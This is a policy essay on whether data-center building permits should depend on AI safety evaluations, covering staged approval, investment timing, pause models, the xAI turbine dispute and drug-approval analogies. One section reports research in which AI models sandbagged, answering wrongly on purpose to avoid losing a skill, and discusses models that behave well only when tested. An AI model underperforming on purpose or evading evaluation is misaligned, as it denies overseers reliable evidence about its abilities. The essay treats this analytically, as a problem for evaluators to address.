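If evaluators tested a company's current models before it broke ground on a new site, the results would be weak evidence about models trained three years later with more chips and better methods. A bad result would also be a weak reason to refuse permission, since the company might fix the problem long before the building opened.

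Before construction, an authority can more usefully examine the developer than a model that doesn't exist yet. It can ask whether the company has let outsiders test its earlier models, whether it has reported incidents promptly and whether its security plan is adequate. It can also require features that would be expensive to add later, such as secure rooms, meters that record how much computing each customer uses, and a way to shut down part of the site. These conditions let the authority impose and check requirements on a future model once it exists, but they don't establish that the model will be safe.

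A test result fits better as a condition for the next stage of a campus. Suppose an authority had barred buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene from operating until evaluators had tested the largest model trained in the first two. By Epoch AI's dates, the next pair opened about five months after the second building. At the speed assumed above, a 90-day training run in the first two buildings would use about 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Evaluators would then have had about two months to test the model before the next pair was ready.

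The third and fourth buildings doubled the computing power on the site, so the evaluators would have had to judge whether a model trained with twice as much computing power was likely to be safe, given what they had just seen. That is difficult because new abilities can appear as models grow and methods improve, but it is easier than judging an eightfold increase from the first building to the complete campus. Small stages help here, as they do with water forecasts, because each decision relies on recent evidence about something of similar size.

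This arrangement has a serious flaw, however, because the site and the model belong to different companies. If OpenAI's model failed its test, Crusoe and Oracle would have idle buildings and chips, while OpenAI could train its next model at another site. The authority would also have to decide whether the buildings could open for another tenant whose models had passed. If it allowed this, it would make more sense to apply the condition to the tenant than to the site. If not, Oracle would lose money because of a failure it could not have prevented.

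Waiting is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that two finished buildings in Abilene cost $7.8 billion. If everything in them lasted five years, each idle month would waste about $130 million of that.

A condition on the training run costs much less, because the same chips can earn money running existing models for customers while evaluators review the developer's safety case. The review still delays the developer's new model, which may matter a great deal in a competitive industry.

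Evaluators could also test a model during training, perhaps at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and again each time the total doubled. A 90-day run on the complete Abilene campus would use about 6.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, so they would test the model six times before the run ended. The first two tests would be only 34 hours apart, while the last doubling would take about six weeks. If training stopped for two weeks at each test, the run would take almost twice as long. A regulator would probably let training continue during the early tests and require a stop only for the later ones.

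### Who would decide that a model has passed?

County commissions, utilities and air quality agencies could not run AI safety evaluations themselves, so they would have to rely on a certificate from someone else. A permit might, for example, bar construction of a second phase until a federal testing body has reported on the models trained in the first. Local governments would probably have trouble defending such a condition in court, because American zoning law generally requires conditions to relate to the use of the land and its effects on the surroundings. A state or federal law could settle the legal question, but Congress might then prefer to regulate the developer directly.

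The proposals differ on which federal body should be in charge. Executive Order 14141 assigned model testing to Commerce and left the leases to Defense and Energy. The 2025 Senate bill would give testing to Energy. Sanders and Casar want a new department with a board of scientific advisers. Commerce and Energy already employ technical staff, but both also promote American industry. A new department could be more independent, but it would take time to hire people who understand the models, many of whom now work for the companies it would regulate.

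One advantage of separating the tester from the body that grants permission is that an outside tester has less reason to accept a weak result than a department that wants to fill its land or complete a power project. Independent auditors could add another check, but their incentives depend on who chooses and pays them. An auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract may be reluctant to delay a multi-billion-dollar site.

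Testers also need a definition of passing. Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is fairly easy, because one successful demonstration is enough, but showing that it lacks the ability is much harder. If a model behaves dangerously in one of every 1,000 conversations, 300 independent tests have a 74% chance of missing the problem. With 3,000 tests, the chance falls to about 5%. At that rate of dangerous behavior, a model with millions of users would behave dangerously thousands of times a day.

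### When a model behaves differently in tests

Those figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which it may not. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), researchers at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, let models find a document warning that a high score in arithmetic would lead to the removal of that skill. Several models then gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly, a behavior known as *sandbagging*. The setting was artificial and the models are now old, but a rule that closes a data center when a model scores well on a dangerous task could create a similar incentive.

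If a model can recognize tests, running more of them doesn't solve the problem, because it could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Evaluators can make their tests look more like ordinary use, or briefly train the model on the dangerous task to see what it can do. They can also study its internal workings for signs that it is holding back. None of these methods gives a guarantee, and all require much deeper access to the model than a customer has. The evaluation clause in Executive Order 14141 called for collaboration with the company but didn't specify this level of access.

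If passing a safety test allowed a company to construct its next $8 billion of buildings, the company would be tempted to train its model on material similar to the test. Classified tests, which the 2025 Senate bill includes, make that harder, but they also make it harder for outside scientists to find mistakes in the tests or for a company to challenge an unfair result.

All this is a reason not to grant permanent permission for anything based on an evaluation. If a regulator later learns that a model concealed an ability, it can restrict the model, provided the company still controls the weights. It can't easily restrict a data center campus that has already been built. Evaluation results are therefore better suited to permissions that expire and need renewal, such as a license to run a particular model for a year.

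### Should buildings be the lever at all?

The best argument for tying permission to build to safety evaluations is that data centers are easy to find and count, even for a government that doesn't trust its ability to test models. A large campus takes years to construct, shows up in satellite images and needs a grid connection or its own power plant. Sastry, Heim and colleagues pointed out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute, unlike algorithms and data, can be detected, counted and withheld, and that a few companies control the supply of advanced chips.

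A limit on construction would also work without a good safety test. If evaluators can't tell whether a model is deceiving them, slower growth in compute at least gives them more time to improve their methods. Sanders gave a similar reason when he announced the moratorium bill, saying that Congress was "way behind" in understanding AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

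But a halt on construction would not affect the data centers that already exist. The six buildings running at Abilene in September 2026 could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than two days. Their tenant could go on training new models there for years, and better methods would let it train more capable models on the same chips. If the danger comes from the next few models, a moratorium on buildings would come too late. It would also protect companies that already have large campuses from competitors that don't.

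A limit on new data centers would also stop a great deal of harmless work, because it would apply to running finished models for customers as well as to training. A rule on large training runs can apply to training alone, but it depends on records from the companies or on monitoring inside the data center.

A condition on training or release is the better tool for addressing the risk from a particular model. A limit on construction makes more sense for someone who thinks AI as a whole is advancing too fast to be tested properly. The two can work together if the building permit requires the security, records and access that evaluators will need, and a later license for each large training run sets what the computers may be used for. Congress would have to pass a law to create that license, while a federal agency leasing out land could put the building terms into its next contract.

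## When is it worth waiting for a milestone?

Two idle buildings at Abilene waste about $130 million a month. A delay therefore makes sense only if someone learns something in the meantime that could change the developer's decision about the next stage.

Economists call the benefit of delay the *value of waiting*. It arises because a company that makes an irreversible investment today gives up the chance to see how things turn out first. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out what that chance is worth in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) made the approach standard. The simplest rule is to invest as soon as a project is worth more than it costs. In their model, the company should hold out until the project is worth β/(β − 1) times its cost, where

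β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

Here r is the interest rate, σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year, and δ is the share of that value the company gives up by waiting a year. If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, β equals 2, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

Waiting is probably less worthwhile for an AI data center, because demand for computing is strong and a late campus loses customers to competitors. If a year's delay loses 20% of the value and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold drops to about 1.12 times the cost.

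### A second stage worth $10 billion

Deciding whether to wait for a milestone is simpler, because most of the uncertainty ends on one day. Suppose a developer can build the second stage of a campus now or wait to learn whether a condition will hold. The condition holds with probability p, in which case the stage is worth V after all costs. If the developer builds now and the condition fails, it loses L. Waiting costs a share d of V.

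Building now is worth pV − (1−p)L on average. If the developer waits for a perfect test, it builds only when the condition holds, so waiting is worth p(1−d)V. Waiting is better when

(1−p)L > pVd

The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids, and the right side is the expected value that the delay gives up.

Take p = 0.8, V = $10 billion, L = $6 billion and d = 0.1. Building now is worth $8 billion minus $1.2 billion, or $6.8 billion. Waiting is worth $7.2 billion, so the developer should wait, but the advantage is only $0.4 billion. Building now is better if the delay costs more than 15% of V, or if the developer is more than about 86% sure that the condition will hold. If the stage would earn its money evenly over five years and each month of delay lost a month's earnings, a six-month delay would cost 10% of V and a nine-month delay would cost 15%.

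Real tests make mistakes. If this one wrongly passes 25% of bad cases and wrongly stops 5% of good ones, waiting is worth only $6.54 billion, and the developer should build now. The false stops reduce the value of waiting by $0.36 billion and the false passes reduce it by $0.3 billion. The false stops have the larger effect, despite their lower rate, because good cases are four times as common as bad ones and each has more money at stake. Eliminating either kind of error would make waiting the better choice again.

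Letting developers retake the test helps, but not enough to justify waiting. If every stopped project could try once more, after a further delay costing another 10% of V, most of the good ones would pass, but so would a quarter of the bad ones if the errors were independent. Waiting would then be worth $6.62 billion, still less than building now.

Power milestones can be tested more accurately than safety milestones, which is a good reason to treat them differently. An engineer can tell with almost complete certainty whether a substation works. A safety test that missed 74% of bad cases, like the earlier one with 300 conversations, would make waiting worth only $6.31 billion here, even if it never stopped a good case. A test with no false stops would have to catch at least two-thirds of the bad cases to justify the delay.

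### What the simple case leaves out

The example counts only the developer's own money, and treats the delay, the loss and the test as fixed. Small changes can reverse the answer:

| Assumption | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | $6.8bn | $7.2bn |
| Imperfect test | $6.8bn | $6.54bn |
| Perfect test, but delay costs 20% of V | $6.8bn | $6.4bn |
| Perfect test, but the developer would lose only $3bn | $7.4bn | $7.2bn |
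| Imperfect test, and failure costs outsiders another $3bn | $6.2bn | $6.39bn |
| No test, so nobody learns anything | $6.8bn | $6.0bn |

Harm to third parties is the main reason for an authority to impose a gate. With a perfect test and the original numbers, a sensible developer would wait without an order, because waiting earns it more. With the imperfect test, the developer would build without waiting, but society would do better to wait if a failure also cost outsiders more than about $1.7 billion, say through higher electricity bills or a dangerous model. Delay can also hurt outsiders, because customers go without the extra computing, so the authority has to count both effects.

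A developer that waits for a milestone alone may permanently lose customers to its rivals. It loses much less if they must wait for the same milestone, so a rule that covers the whole industry can make waiting worthwhile for companies that would be right to refuse to wait alone.

The size of the loss depends on whether anyone else wants the asset. Microsoft came to Abilene soon after OpenAI dropped its expansion, which suggests that a well-located campus keeps much of its value after losing a tenant, though a specialized substation in a remote place may not. The example also assumes that the developer has not yet spent the money for the second stage, which is often untrue by the time the developer reaches a gate.

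Sometimes a developer can learn what it needs to know only by building, as with how much water the Stratos campus will use. Suppose the developer could build a quarter of the second stage now, learn for certain from that quarter whether the condition holds, and then decide on the rest. This plan would be worth $7.1 billion, compared with $6.8 billion for building everything at once and $6.0 billion for waiting and learning nothing. This is the best economic case for stages, provided the early part resembles the later ones.

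### Waiting while the chips pile up

In the example, the second stage doesn't change during the wait. During a pause in AI training, however, companies can keep installing chips. The economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University examined the consequences in a set of preprints in late 2026, comparing the AI Futures Project's four options for pacing AI. His illustrative calibrations rest largely on that group's judgments, and he says the calibrations are not estimates. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked its output.

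*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one AI lab during a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The lab spends half its compute on *capability research* (making models stronger), 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers.

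Gan assumes that the lab's compute doubles every six months. Suppose the lab has 100 units and would use 50 for capability research. If it stops that research for a year, it will have 400 units when it resumes, and the 50 it needs to take the same first step will be one-eighth of the total. One-eighth is also enough for every later step, because the compute needed to follow the full-speed path grows at the same rate as the lab's total. The lab can therefore reach every later milestone a year late using one-eighth of its compute instead of one-half.

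In one plan, the lab spends the whole year on safety research, then repeats the full-speed path and puts all its spare compute into more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Customers get no services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Another plan pauses for seven and a half months and keeps some compute for customers. They lose only 4.1% of that value, but the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

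A lab can also reduce risk without waiting. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying capabilities. In these models, waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the further reduction in risk justifies the delay.

The benefit of one more month's pause depends on how much danger lies ahead. Gan measures danger by *cumulative hazard*, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. If a month of safety research adds m units of protection, the hazard still ahead is A, and the models already running add w a month, then a short pause saves

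mA − w

for each month it lasts. At the start of the takeoff period, with the usual 5% of compute on safety, this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 15.9 it turns negative, because the existing models have become dangerous and little of the path remains to protect. The trade-off resembles the one for the second stage of the campus, with exposure to existing models replacing lost revenue as the cost of delay. This calculation leaves out compute growth.

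The best time to pause also depends on how well lessons from today's models carry over. Under Gan's main assumptions, pausing at the start is best. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the knowledge gained at the start is lost, the best start for a 12-month pause moves to month 9.2. Even then, choosing the best month helps only modestly, since the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8.

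In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points even when safety research produces nothing. The lab resumes with more compute, so it spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. This result assumes that a sudden jump in capability is no riskier than the same gain made slowly. If fast jumps are riskier, the compute stored up during the pause could make the pause harmful, which AI researchers call the *overhang* problem.

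### Can a lab meet the condition in time?

Waiting is also no use if the condition cannot be met. Gan considers a regulator that promises to always keep the hazard at or below about 4.9% a month across the industry and to delay no capability by more than a year. The year represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

Without any protection, the final model has a hazard 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's assumed productivity, and all of them together take about 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the extra year. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

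That calculation leaves no compute for developing the model. Gan's plan to spend a year on safety research and then repeat the full-speed path works if the research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. He leaves open whether it works between 57% and 69%. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units, so a regulator could not say whether it is high enough. An authority that sets a fixed date for a safety milestone has the same problem, because it may be requiring something that no amount of effort can deliver by then.

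### When one company waits and others don't

The single-lab model uses a deadline in place of rival labs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete to finish first. When they race, they complete the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research chosen to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

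The labs race even though delay would help them all. Each lab bears only part of the danger it adds, and a lab that slows down is less likely to win the commercial prize. In Gan's main case, the prize explains most of the gap between the labs' pace and the slower pace that would help them all. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. A gate on a single company's campus or training run would probably have the same problem.

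A national rule can also backfire if another country keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. In its model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% when both race. A monthly risk limit on the leader alone raises that chance to 97%, because the leader slows down late in the period and the follower catches up when the models are most dangerous. A policy that spreads the delay over the whole period, by holding the leader to 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety, lowers the chance to 41%.

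### How long two countries could keep a pause

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but either could restart in secret. If the follower did so at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is twice its six-month lag, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. Its compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program that starts later would move faster. The leader would therefore have less time to notice and respond the longer the pause lasts, even though the capability gap stays the same.

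Gan gives each country illustrative payoffs of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it restarts alone and gets away with it. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5. With 12 months to catch a cheater, this takes fairly light monitoring. As the window shortens, the countries must pay for more:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (detections a month) | Payoff after monitoring costs |
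|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Once the last column falls below 1.0, each country would rather race than pay for monitoring. That happens at month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can sustain the pause through month 31.8. The model stops applying then because Gan's planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up, not because cooperation fails. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't sustain a pause even at the start.

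Other changes matter nearly as much. If the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, the pause lasts through month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If both countries also agree to do the same safety research, and can verify it, the pause lasts through month 25.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, too quickly for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

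Month 18.9 is therefore a poor guide to how long a real treaty would last. Gan says he has no evidence for the national values he chose, and his payoffs assume much milder risks than the rest of his scenario. When he uses the scenario's risks, the countries can sustain a pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, and the follower knows it. The model also treats 32% as enough deterrence, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even when cooperation is possible, a race between the two countries is also a stable outcome.

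The benefit of a long pause depends just as heavily on whether the danger ends everywhere as soon as one of the two countries completes the takeoff period. If it does, a 24-month pause by both leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance is 79%.

### What slower construction would change

The pauses Gan models stop capability research while data centers keep growing. Staged approval of campuses could instead slow the growth of compute itself. Gan assumes the regulator doesn't affect that growth, so his results don't directly test a limit on construction. But he varies the growth rate, and the effects differ between the two models.

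For a single lab, slower growth makes it harder to catch up after a pause:

| Compute doubles every | Share of compute needed to repeat the full-speed path a year late |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 25% |
| 24 months | 35.4% |
| No growth | 50% |

A lab whose compute doubles once a year would need a quarter of it for capability research instead of an eighth, leaving less for safety research and customers. The loss is moderate because extra safety compute has diminishing returns. In a version of the model where danger comes only from running AI models, the plan to pause and then repeat the path needs safety research to be 3.3% more productive than the theoretical minimum if compute doubles every six months, and 17% more productive if compute doesn't grow. In Gan's paper on safety funding, growth matters even less to the choice between taking compute from customers and taking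 it from capability research.

For two countries, faster compute growth shortens an agreement. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. The main text gives no date for slower growth, but the equations seem to imply that the agreement would last longer. Gan provides a formula for two countries with equal capability, where cheating becomes worthwhile once it produces a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress. With his growth rate, the pause lasts until month 12.4. Changing only the doubling time, to 12 months, gives about month 22, which is inferred from his formula and not a result he reports. The equations imply that if compute stopped growing, the time to catch up would stay constant and this particular limit on the agreement would disappear.

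Whose compute slows down also matters. Halving only the growth of the follower's research capacity raises its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. The leader's compute doesn't appear in the equation for how quickly the follower reaches a paused leader. By inference, American limits on American campuses would not give the United States any more time to respond to a secret foreign program. They would also leave American labs with less spare compute for safety research after a pause. To get the longer agreement, both countries would have to slow construction, and each would need a way to check that the other had.

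## What happens when a condition is not met?

A condition that a county attaches to a building permit works only if someone can measure whether the developer has met it and actually does so. The developer must also face a penalty it can estimate in advance and expect the authority to impose it. Two countries that agreed to slow construction would have the same problem on a larger scale, since each would want to know whether the other was complying and what to do if it wasn't.

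A local government has to set up most of its enforcement powers before it grants the permit. The AI Now Institute's *Post-Approval Transparency Measures* recommends monthly public reports on water and electricity use, along with the power to revoke a conditional use permit or a certificate of occupancy. The institute also warns that a city may have to amend its zoning code to allow larger fines and check whether it can legally revoke an occupancy certificate. A city that looks into this only after a breach may have no usable penalty.

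### xAI's gas turbines

The best-documented dispute over a missing permit at an AI data center concerns Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI. In 2024 it began running gas turbines at its first large data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. It did not first apply for an air permit, relying instead on a 364-day exemption, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. By June 2025 the county health department was considering an application for 15 turbines, while the Southern Environmental Law Center said the site had as many as 35. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports.

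The company then did much the same on a larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. In July 2025 an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) about plans to generate power there with turbines. Four days later the agency replied that the turbines would not need an air permit. This depended on the turbines counting as "mobile", because they sat on trailers, and "temporary", because they would run for less than 12 months.

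| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven | Position of the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | State has said they need no air permit |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | No change |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 | No change |
| March 2026 | 27 | State permits 41 permanent turbines, but not the temporary ones |
| May 2026 | 46 | State is "evaluating the situation" |
| June 2026 | 57 | Justice Department asks a court to dismiss a lawsuit against xAI |
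| July 30, 2026 | 69 | State sets retirement dates |
| August 31, 2026 | 58 | xAI has shut off the first 11 |

The figures up to March come from the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court on April 14. Our Tupelo's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits* reports that in May the NAACP believed there were 33 turbines, until MDEQ confirmed 46. The June figure comes from court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In mid-July, Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) reported a higher number, found in the regulator's emails. The last row subtracts the turb
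ines shut down according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026).

The public had trouble keeping count of the turbines partly because the state did not require notice. In December 2025, a consultant for xAI gave MDEQ a week's notice that nine more were coming. But the agency said in May that the company did not have to report additions (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*).

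If the exemption didn't apply, the plant was large enough to need a major permit, which requires the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the usual threshold. According to the complaint, only the 14 turbines of one model had catalytic equipment to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

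### A temporary exemption that lasts two years

The exemption's expiry date did little to limit the plant as a whole, because the 12 months ran separately for each turbine and MDEQ did not cap the number of turbines. The newest turbines arrived in July 2026 and may run until July 14, 2027, so a plant that the state considers temporary can operate for almost two years.

MDEQ also extended some deadlines when they came due. The July 30 order allows 13 turbines to run past 12 months, three of them by up to five months. xAI had asked for more time because supply problems were delaying its permanent turbines. The agency declined to give Rozier any reason beyond what was in the order.

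In return, xAI accepted tighter terms in MDEQ's *Agreed Order*. It cannot add any more mobile turbines after July 15, 2026, and must report every two weeks which ones it has shut down. It also had to begin emissions tests on 14 turbines within 60 days. The tests could have started as late as the end of September, almost 14 months after the first turbines reached the site.

Federal regulators had already weakened the case for the exemption. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalized new rules for turbines. Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*, thought one provision could complicate xAI's expansion. Earthjustice, in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, reads the rules as requiring permits before such turbines run. The head of MDEQ's air division told the Memphis Flyer that he had seen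 no language requiring this, so the decision remained with the state.

In March the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW, while roughly 20 turbines were already powering Colossus 2, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The permit did not cover the temporary turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) has appealed the permit.

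### What the court has decided

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter, which matters most when the regulator sees no violation. In June the Justice Department asked to join a citizen suit over the Southaven data center and have it dismissed, calling the data center "a matter of paramount national security". Mississippi's governor and a senior Defense Department official supported the request.

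Judge Debra Brown let the department join on October 19 but refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that Congress meant citizens to be able to sue even when governments choose not to enforce the law, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On October 30 she also rejected xAI's request for dismissal and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The turbines were too large for the exemption, and they are not self-propelled or meant to be moved while running.

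That ruling addressed the central issue in the dispute, but it did not shut down any turbines. MDEQ responded that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it. By November xAI had installed eight of its permitted turbines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. The state's schedule still let many of the temporary turbines run into 2027. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reported that the federal government asked for permission to appeal at the end of that month.

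### Why the fines may not deter anyone

If the NAACP wins, the court can impose a penalty of up to $124,426 for each day of violation, according to the complaint. From August 1, 2025, to the ruling on October 30, 2026, the maximum for one continuing violation would be about $57 million. The court could count several violations a day, or set a lower amount.

Obeying the rule could have cost far more. The first 27 turbines can supply 495 MW, enough for about 330 MW of computers at Abilene's ratio of facility power to IT power. At Abilene's prices, a campus of that size would cost about $12.5 billion. If everything in it lasted five years, leaving it idle would waste almost $7 million a day. The daily fine is less than 2% of that, so a developer with no other source of power would save money by running the turbines, even if it were certain to be fined.

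An order to shut down the turbines would be a much stronger deterrent. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, asked for one in May, but the court had not ruled by October 30. Even a strong penalty deters much less when the operator can count on six months of power before a judge decides.

MDEQ has been much stricter with xAI about rainwater. Builders in Mississippi need a permit covering the dirt and chemicals that rain washes off a construction site. At a meeting in July 2026, the agency realized that xAI had started work on about 30 acres without one, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. Inspectors visited the next day, and in August the agency announced it would seek the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day.

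The company has told investors that it might have to pay up to $6.1 million, the maximum daily fine for 244 days. Mississippi fined developers $4,200 and $10,200 in two earlier stormwater cases, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI hit with multi-million dollar fine*. But $6.1 million is only 0.03% of the $20 billion that xAI plans to invest in Southaven. Construction had apparently been going on for about six months before anyone from the agency noticed.

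The difference in treatment probably has a lot to do with MDEQ's earlier advice to xAI. Nobody disputes that construction needs a stormwater permit, but the agency had told xAI in writing that the turbines didn't need a permit. Penalizing the company over them would have meant admitting that the agency had made a mistake.

### Drugs sold before the final trial

Medicine has a much longer record of giving permission first and checking a condition later. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted *accelerated approval* to some drugs for serious illnesses. The company has to show that the drug improves a measure, such as tumor size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It can then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't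 pursue it diligently.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed accelerated drug approvals in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022). The FDA had granted accelerated approval to 278 applications by the end of 2021. About half had since won full approval, and roughly one in eight had lost approval, voluntarily or not. The other 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of these had at least one trial past its original completion date, four of them by more than five years. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, spent over $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

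Most companies do finish their trials, so conditions checked after approval are still useful. But a company whose trial is late keeps selling the drug, much as xAI kept running its turbines. Withdrawing a drug can take years even after it clearly fails a trial. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Confirmatory trial results reported in 2019 showed that it didn't work, and the FDA proposed withdrawing it the following year. The manufacturer contested this, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

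Under a December 2022 change in the law, the FDA may require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency said this would generally mean that the trial had started enrolling patients. By the date of approval, the FDA must also specify conditions for the trial, which can include enrollment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every six months, and the FDA now has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

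A similar rule could work for data centers. Mississippi could have required emissions monitors on the exhaust stacks before the first turbine ran. An authority that wanted safety evaluations could require that testers have access to the developer's models and an agreed schedule before the next building received power. This would not prevent every delay. xAI was already replacing its temporary turbines, having applied for permanent ones in summer 2025, but late deliveries still pushed back the retirement dates.

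The comparison with drug approval is good on incentives, because companies benefit from delay in both cases, but weaker on evidence. A confirmatory trial tests the same drug that doctors will keep prescribing, whereas an AI developer may replace its model several times while a campus is under construction. Almost everyone accepts survival as a measure of a drug's success, but evaluators have no equally accepted measure of AI safety. The FDA also has decades of experience judging trials, while no authority yet has comparable experience judging whether an AI model is safe.

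### A pledge without a penalty

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge has none of the means of enforcement that the drug law provides. President Trump established it by proclamation on March 4, 2026, and seven leading technology and AI companies accepted its terms. According to Mondaq, they promised to:

- pay for all the new power generation that their data centers need
- bear the full cost of the grid upgrades that serve their sites
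- negotiate special electricity rates, with minimum payments regardless of how much they use
- invest in local hiring and training
- work with grid operators on reliability, and make backup generators available in emergencies where feasible

The pledge isn't legally binding, carries no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. Compliance would also be hard to measure. If a company signs a contract with a new wind farm, for example, someone would have to decide whether the wind farm would have been built anyway. A company could also keep the promise about new generation by running its own gas turbines without an air permit.

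The pledge may still have some influence through state regulators. The proclamation describes the commitments as national policy, so a consumer group could cite them when it objects to a utility's plans, even if the developer never signed. State regulators can then put similar terms into a tariff, which does bind the customer. They approved 29 tariffs for large loads in 2025, and another 77 were pending across 36 states.

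A minimum bill like the one in Ohio needs little enforcement. The utility reads the meter and sends a bill, without having to prove that the customer did anything wrong. A forfeited deposit is similar, because the utility already holds the money. This approach suits conditions on electricity use, which utilities already measure for billing, much better than conditions on what a data center computes.

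### Checking how a site uses its chips

A gas turbine is fairly easy to watch. Some of those in Southaven have exhaust stacks as tall as a three-story building, and thermal images from a plane showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running on October 31, 2025. Journalists later filmed the plant with a thermal drone for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Computing gives an outsider much less to see, and the common checks each leave something out:

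| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing the site could do | What the chips did |
| Measuring power | Roughly how hard the computers worked | Which jobs used the power |
| Inspecting the site | Whether the equipment matches the plans | Software changes after the visit |
| Reading training records | Which models the operator says it trained | Runs it left out or described falsely |

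If the operator has to declare all its jobs, an inspector can combine the checks by estimating how much computing the declared jobs needed and comparing the total with the chip count and the power readings. A large gap suggests that the operator has left something out.

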